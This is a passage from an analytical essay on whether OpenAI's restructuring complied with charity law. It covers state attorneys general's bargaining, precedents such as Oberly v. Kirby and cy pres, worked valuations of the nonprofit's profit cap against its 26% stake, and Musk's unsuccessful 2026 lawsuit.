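However, rivals often gain when the law restrains OpenAI. When Meta wrote to Bonta, for example, it had no charitable interest in the matter but a strong reason to want a competitor restrained. Rivals might therefore support charity law as long as it applied to someone else. They would be less reliable allies if OpenAI offered them something in return for dropping the issue.

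The reply also requires only modest assumptions about the near future. In 2026 several developers are close together, and none has godlike power. OpenAI still responds to subpoenas, though grudgingly, and appoints directors before a deadline. The duties apply under these conditions, while Alexander's doubt is for now about a possible future.

### Officials who bargain and choose their targets

Officials make deals as well as enforce the law, which the argument so far has left out. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, described "extensive negotiations" and listed among the results a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. The opening of the memorandum refers to thousands of jobs, more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy, and tax revenue. These benefit Californians, but OpenAI's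 charity exists for everyone. A state that wants to keep a large employer has a reason to be lenient with it.

The bargain seems to have helped the public, since even OpenAI's critics preferred the final version to its first plan. Keeping the headquarters in California also makes it easier for Bonta's office to supervise the company. But the officials settled without asking a court whether charity law allowed the restructuring. If it did, they obtained extra protection without giving anything up, but if it didn't, they agreed not to enforce the law in return for concessions. A strict believer in the rule of law should be uncomfortable with leaving that question unresolved, even if the settlement was wise.

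Officials also choose which companies to pursue. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Attorneys general are politicians, and a famous company that has just admitted a frightening accident is an attractive target.

This complaint is stronger against the lawsuit than against a case under the 2025 agreement. No other developer signed that agreement, so holding only OpenAI to it isn't unfair. But nuisance and unfair competition laws bind everyone, and if other companies have been as careless, equal treatment means suing them too. Unlike them, OpenAI has a known victim, which is a normal reason to sue it first. Federal officials have also looked beyond OpenAI; according to the report card, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents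 from both OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

Some enforcement could make AI less safe. One of the 16 requests in Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Investigators may want these people as witnesses, but an employee who expects the state to get their name has a reason to keep quiet about the next badly run test. In a company whose safety committee is part-time, such employees may be the first to notice a problem.

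## The argument from charitable assets and donors' gifts

Much of what attorneys general and OpenAI bargain over belongs to neither of them. People give money to a charity for its stated purpose. They can't take it back if they change their minds, and the charity's managers can't spend it on a cause they prefer. A treasurer who spends a church's roof fund on a car does wrong even if the roof never leaks. Likewise, diverting OpenAI's charitable assets would be wrong whether the company reached AGI first, came fifth or went bankrupt.

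People who think the race to AGI is mostly hype can still object to what OpenAI did. In 2025, an online commenter on its plan wrote, "I don't think AGI will be invented particularly soon", but thought a charity shouldn't "be able to violate its own mission like this". The commenter admitted knowing nothing about American nonprofit law, which allows more than this intuition suggests.

### What the gifts paid for

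According to Chan Loui, who directs a centre for nonprofit law at UCLA, donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million, while investors put in more than $20 billion under the capped-profit structure. Donors therefore supplied less than 1% of the money, so it may seem odd for a charity to claim most of the result.

A charity owns whatever its gifts turn into. If an orphans' trust buys a field and someone finds oil under it, the trust owns the oil. Investors who pay for the drilling get what their contract gives them. In its contract, OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and took on no obligation to make a profit. Investors who signed that contract have a weak claim to anything above the cap on their returns, however much they invested.

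Some people contributed things other than money. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in a late-2024 interview with Chan Loui that many scientists would have refused to join an ordinary company, and that officials may have trusted OpenAI more because it was a nonprofit. These people have no legal share in the charity, and many of the scientists have become rich from their equity. But they relied on a promise, which is a moral reason to keep it.

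The wording of that promise has also changed. Chan Loui said in the interview that OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation committed it to seek to "open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The later certificate replaced "open source" with "distribute". Someone who donated in 2016 did so under the earlier wording. However, the change may make little legal difference, because the words "when applicable" give OpenAI so much discretion.

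### The Kirby family's foundation

Not for Private Gain rested much of its legal case on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision. Fred Kirby controlled a charitable foundation that his family had endowed in 1931. He replaced his siblings on its board with his wife and children, and the siblings sued. Delaware's attorney general joined the litigation and challenged the foundation's sale of its shares in a company called Alleghany back to Alleghany. All four directors who approved the sale owned large blocks of Alleghany stock, so they could have gained from a low price.

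The judges held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They exceed their powers if they do anything that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals. The coalition quoted both phrases against OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control.

Fred Kirby won the case, though this is less often mentioned. The attorney general had asked the court to apply trust law, which almost forbids trustees from making deals with themselves. The court instead applied corporate law, which is more flexible, because the founder had chosen to set up a corporation. Under corporate law, directors can approve a deal in which they have a personal interest if independent directors also approve it, or if they can prove to a court that both the price and the bargaining were fair. The judges found the sale to Alleghany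 fair because tax law obliged the foundation to sell, any other buyer would have demanded a discount, and Alleghany paid the market price.

They also explained that a fair price must leave the charity better off than its next-best alternative would, and that the asset should be valued by what it is worth to the charity, not to the buyer.

That test favors OpenAI's critics. The Kirby foundation owned shares to earn money for grants, so exchanging them for other investments did not affect its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit owned a company to influence how AGI develops, and no law forced it to sell. The value of control to the nonprofit therefore depends on how much control advances its mission, and that value may be far more than a buyer would pay.

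Other parts of the ruling help OpenAI. The court refused to second-guess directors' decisions that are valid on their face. It also held that an attorney general who doesn't challenge a self-interested deal in effect ratifies it on the beneficiaries' behalf. California and Delaware chose not to object in October 2025, so anyone else challenging the restructuring would have a hard time persuading a Delaware judge.

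### When a charity may change its purpose

A charity can still exist after its purpose is gone, as a fund for smallpox patients would have once the disease was eradicated. In such cases, courts apply a doctrine called *cy pres*, from the French for "as near as possible". Chan Loui explains that a court can redirect a charity's existing assets only if the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and that the new purpose must be reasonably close to the old one. The attorney general takes part in the case.

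"Impracticable" was the only one of these that OpenAI could plausibly have argued, since it said it couldn't raise enough money with the nonprofit in charge. Chan Loui didn't think this was enough, because the nonprofit's purpose is to make AGI benefit humanity, and a slower company could still work on that.

Her objection would be weaker if only the first company to develop AGI mattered. But Altman had stopped assuming a single winner when he dropped the cap on investors' returns, so he could hardly argue that a slower OpenAI would be useless. His best reply is that even being one of many competitors now costs more than investors will pay if their returns are capped.

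OpenAI avoided the problem by arguing that it was changing its activities and not its purpose, since the nonprofit would still use its share of the profits to benefit humanity. Chan Loui found this argument plausible for a charity with a general purpose but not for OpenAI, whose main activity was overseeing the development of AGI.

The 1977 California case *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, which the coalition also cites, supports her. A nonprofit had leased out its hospital and wanted to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. Although clinics are a good cause, the court held that the charity existed to run a hospital. However, American law has tended to give nonprofit boards wide authority to rewrite their organizations' purposes, except where donors restricted their gifts. How firmly a purpose binds a board depends a good deal on the state, the documents and the judge.

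### A fair price for control, or no price

Some critics of the 2024 plan wanted the nonprofit to receive a fair price for giving up control, but the coalition thought the nonprofit shouldn't sell control at any price.

Buyers typically pay 20% to 40% extra for a controlling stake in an ordinary company. In late 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and the press reported that the nonprofit would receive about $37.5 billion in shares. A 40% premium would have raised the value of the nonprofit's shares to $52.5 billion. Chan Loui had also heard a figure of about $80 billion, roughly half the company. The coalition complained that OpenAI's plan put no value on control. The shares would replace the nonprofit's existing right to profits, so the nonprofit might receive nothing for giving up control.

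Wiblin suggested imagining an auction in which Microsoft, Google and the world's governments all bid. This would probably produce a very high price. But if price were the only consideration, a charity set up so that AGI wouldn't belong to Google would have to sell the company to Google if Google bid the most. Chan Loui pointed out that if the shares ended up with many small owners, none of them would gain control, so none would have a reason to pay extra for it.

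The coalition argued that the nonprofit controlled one of the few companies that might build AGI, and that no amount of cash would buy it a similar position elsewhere. Wiblin added that foundations already struggle to spend more than a few billion dollars well on making AI safer. OpenAI's plan also directed the money towards health care, education and science. The coalition compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology that sold control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

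The coalition also pointed to the Hershey trust, which runs a school for poor children and controls the chocolate company. When the trust tried to sell the company in 2002, a Pennsylvania court blocked the sale, doubting that even a premium for control could make up for the loss. That precedent is only moderately helpful because the judges considered the close ties between the trust, the company and the surrounding town. OpenAI's case concerns the whole of humanity, and a loss to humanity is much harder to show in court.

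The no-price argument is weakest in assuming that the nonprofit really had control, which the board's failed attempt to remove Altman puts in doubt. Wiblin thought a director could reasonably conclude that the board would never be able to steer the company and should take the money and work independently. If nobody can exercise the right to control the company, that right isn't priceless. But a better-prepared board might do better, so selling the right for good would have been a drastic response.

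In the end OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors, so the coalition won most of this argument. The remaining question was whether the nonprofit received a fair price for the profits above the cap, which it gave up in exchange for ordinary shares.

### What the profit cap was worth

It is hard to work out how much investors could have received in total, because OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each of them. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, describes a company whose investors were entitled to different parts of the future profits.

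Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, had earlier estimated that all the investors' capped claims together came to about $272 billion, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Suppose that investors are paid first, up to that amount, and the nonprofit gets everything else. If *V* is the total value that OpenAI ever pays out, in billions of today's dollars, then the nonprofit gets:

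- under the cap: *V* − 272, or nothing if *V* is below 272
- under the new structure: 0.26 × *V*

| Total value ($ billion) | Nonprofit's share under the cap | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 28 | 78 |
| 368 | 96 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 728 | 260 |
| 10,000 | 9,728 | 2,600 |

The two are equal when 0.74 × *V* = 272, or when *V* is about $368 billion. The nonprofit is better off with shares below that value and with the old arrangement above it. Mowshowitz quotes a scenario by the journalist Garrison Lovely, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth, in which OpenAI reaches $30.9 trillion. The nonprofit would then have received over 99% of that under the cap, compared with 26%, or about $8 trillion, from its stake. Mowshowitz thought it would be silly to base a valuation on that number, but OpenAI had encouraged people to think on this scale.

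Uncertainty about OpenAI's value also made the old claim more valuable than it looks in the table. Suppose OpenAI has a 10% chance of being worth $3 trillion and otherwise fails completely. The old claim would pay $2,728 billion if OpenAI succeeds, so it is worth $273 billion on average, while the shares are worth $78 billion. This is true even though the shares are worth more in the table at OpenAI's average value of $300 billion. The nonprofit gets almost all of its money under the old claim from the good outcome, and investors' losses in other outcomes don't reduce that payment.

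The calculation leaves out a lot:

- The Foundation's warrant for more shares would probably pay out at $10 trillion, so the last row understates the new arrangement.
- OpenAI will issue more shares. If new shares make up a tenth of the enlarged company, a 26% stake shrinks to 23.4%.
- Under the old structure, new investors would have had capped claims too. Another $40 billion at a cap of five times would have added $200 billion to the $272 billion and moved the break-even point to about $638 billion.
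- The caps were reportedly going to rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, although OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. If all of them did, $272 billion would pass $1 trillion in a little over seven years.
- Investors who bought shares in 2025 expected the cap to go. The prices they paid don't tell us what OpenAI would have been worth with the cap in place.

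Levine's figure is also only one estimate. Wiblin had heard totals from $200 billion to $1 trillion, which imply a break-even point between $270 billion and $1.35 trillion. Microsoft alone would be owed $1 trillion if returns on its roughly $10 billion were capped at 100 times the investment, as Chan Loui assumed. That cap is doubtful, because Altman described the cap as "single digits" by 2021, before most of Microsoft's money arrived. A total in the low hundreds of billions seems more likely, at least before any annual increases.

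### Whether the cap needed a single winner

The table suggests that profits could exceed the cap even if no AGI effort were dominant, so Altman's reason for dropping the cap, that it suited a world with one dominant effort, is not convincing. Several technology companies are already worth more than $1 trillion, and none of them can dominate the rest, let alone a state. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May 2026, when Anthropic and Google had models about as good. If OpenAI eventually paid out that much in today's money, the nonprofit would have received $580 billion under the cap, compared with about $222 billion from a 26% stake.

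The earliest investors may have reached their limit even sooner. If they bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, which is a guess, they would have made a hundredfold return once it was worth $300 billion, ignoring dilution. OpenAI reached that valuation in April 2025, the month before Altman's letter.

The best defence of his view is that a valuation isn't a profit. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes. The company is losing money now, but even with a 30% profit margin on those sales, it would take 18 years to pay investors $272 billion. Competition pushes down prices, so a company with several good rivals might never earn enough for the cap to matter.

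The investors evidently thought it might. They pressed OpenAI to remove the cap, and as Chan Loui remarked, they wouldn't have argued about a limit they never expected to reach. But they could have been thinking of a small chance of a very large success. An $852 billion valuation could come from a 5% chance that OpenAI is worth $10 trillion and a 95% chance that it is worth about $370 billion. The nonprofit would then get almost exactly the same from its shares as under the cap in the 95% case, but about $7 trillion less in the 5% case.

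OpenAI's high valuation among rivals doesn't prove that the nonprofit lost money, because that depends on how likely each level of profit is, which nobody knows. But the valuation does show that Altman gave a weak reason for removing the cap. If profits stayed low, the cap would cost investors nothing, and if they were huge, it would work as OpenAI had designed it to. He gave a better reason in the same letter, that the capital structure was too complicated. Investors who hope to sell their shares to the public dislike an unfamiliar cap even if it never reduces their returns.

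### A smaller share of a larger company

OpenAI's defenders can accept the arithmetic and reply that the old company would never have grown as large. If the nonprofit had insisted on keeping its cap on investors' profits, it could have ended up with nearly all the value of a company worth very little. OpenAI raised $40 billion in April 2025, and Chan Loui notes that it might have had to return $20 billion of that if it hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

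How much larger the company has to become depends on what it would have been worth with the cap. At $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received $228 billion. For a 26% stake to be worth the same, the company must be worth $877 billion, or 1.75 times as much. If OpenAI would have reached $1 trillion with the cap, it must now reach $2.8 trillion. For very large values, the required multiple approaches 3.85 (1 ÷ 0.26).

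OpenAI's valuation rose 2.8 times between April 2025 and May 2026. If the restructuring caused most of that increase, the nonprofit may have come out about even or ahead. But other AI companies' valuations rose too, so the restructuring probably caused only part of it. The reply is strongest if OpenAI would otherwise have run out of money, and weakest if it was going to be one of the most valuable companies in the world anyway.

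The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion on paper at the end of 2025, according to its tax filing, which The New York Times obtained. That makes the Foundation the largest American charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the newspaper's report of 1 December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the stake into $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. If the equity was still 26% of the company, the filing implies that OpenAI was worth about $539 billion.

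The Foundation received the $167 billion in exchange for its existing right to every dollar above the investors' caps, which nobody had put a price on. The restructuring can look like a gift because the Foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of that year. With the company valued at $539 billion, Levine's figure would have given the Foundation $267 billion under the old arrangement, again on the unrealistic assumption that the company would have been worth as much with the cap.

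Most of the money is also tied up in one company. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or roughly 0.02% of its stated assets. It spent most of that year as a small nonprofit and has since hired more staff, so that figure is a poor guide to its future giving. But a charity that aims to reduce the risks from AI can't wait as long for cash as one that funds a museum. Wiblin argued in 2024 that a nonprofit with shares it can't sell for years also needs a steady supply of cash, or it won't be able to do much while AGI is being developed.

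The Foundation's wealth, however large it grows, bears only on whether the price was fair. The Foundation is now worth about 1,280 times what donors gave. The coalition had already responded to such figures before the deal, arguing that donors who simply wanted a large return for general good works had much more direct ways to get one.

### California's health insurers

Californians argued over a similar exchange in the 1990s. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit company called WellPoint in 1993. Consumer groups and regulators insisted that the public was owed the charity's value. When the conversion was completed in 1996, two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received a total of more than $3 billion. When OpenAI's restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about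 forty times as much.

It is encouraging that public pressure produced a very large sum in that episode, but the sum may still have been too low. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that her colleague Jill Horwitz, who has studied these conversions, thinks some of the resulting foundations should have received a lot more. The people who run a business usually know its prospects better than the officials who review the price, and they gain if the price is low. OpenAI's profits are far harder to predict than a health insurer's, so there was more room for a mistake in 2025.

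A health charity that sells an insurance company can spend the money on clinics and medical research, which serve much the same purpose, so money is a reasonable substitute for the business. OpenAI's nonprofit would have found it much harder to buy influence over AGI from outside the company. The insurance sales are a precedent for demanding a fair price, but they don't show whether the nonprofit should have been for sale.

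### Who can go to court

Nearly every rule described so far depends on someone being able to enforce it. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the attorney general complained that beneficiaries shouldn't have to rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The judges replied that Delaware law makes the attorney general responsible for enforcement, and that a stricter rule would still need someone to enforce it.

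A charity's own directors can sometimes sue as well. The coalition took the rule that gifts must serve the purpose they were given for from *Holt*, a 1964 California case. In that case, outvoted trustees sued when their college of osteopathy, a branch of medicine with its own tradition, set out to become an ordinary medical school. OpenAI's directors approved the 2025 restructuring unanimously, so there was no outvoted director to sue.

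Once donors have given money without conditions, it belongs to the charity, and they usually have no more right to sue over it than anyone else. Donors who wrote conditions into the gift are in a stronger position. In the Kirby case, the siblings relied on a letter in which the founder's son hoped that later generations of the family would manage the foundation. The court treated the letter as an expression of his hopes with no legal force, because he could have put the wish into the charity's documents and hadn't.

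This rule protects charities from donors who want to run them from outside. It also means that donors may have no way to object if an attorney general settles with the charity they funded. Because Bonta had refused to let Musk sue in the state's name, Musk could sue only on his own behalf.

### Musk's trial

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in 2026. His central claim was that he had given money to a charity, and that Altman and others had breached the trust on which he gave it by turning the charity into a business for private gain. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he sought $150 billion.

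Accounts of how much Musk gave OpenAI differ. Wiblin put it at about $100 million, counting money that Musk gave or committed. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. The figures may differ because Wiblin's includes money that Musk promised but did not pay. By OpenAI's figures, Musk supplied at most about a third of all donations, and he was asking for more than 3,000 times what he gave.

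That multiple would be absurd as a refund to Musk. It makes more sense as compensation for the charity's loss, which would depend on what the company is worth now. But then the money should go to the charity. If a donor could keep it, he would in effect be an investor with better terms than OpenAI ever offered anyone.

In May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. An advisory jury's finding guides the judge, who makes the decision. People who wait too long lose the right to sue even if they were wronged, because evidence disappears and others come to rely on how things stand. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, and Musk brought his federal case in 2024.

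The jury ruled on timing and didn't decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke it by taking investors' money, or whether 26% was a fair exchange for the profits above the cap. Neither the result nor the evidence at the trial proves whether OpenAI's restructuring was lawful. Because the finding concerned one donor's delay, it doesn't by itself stop a state from enforcing the charity's purpose, although two states have already agreed to the new structure.

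On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing before any court had reason to decide what OpenAI owed its donors.
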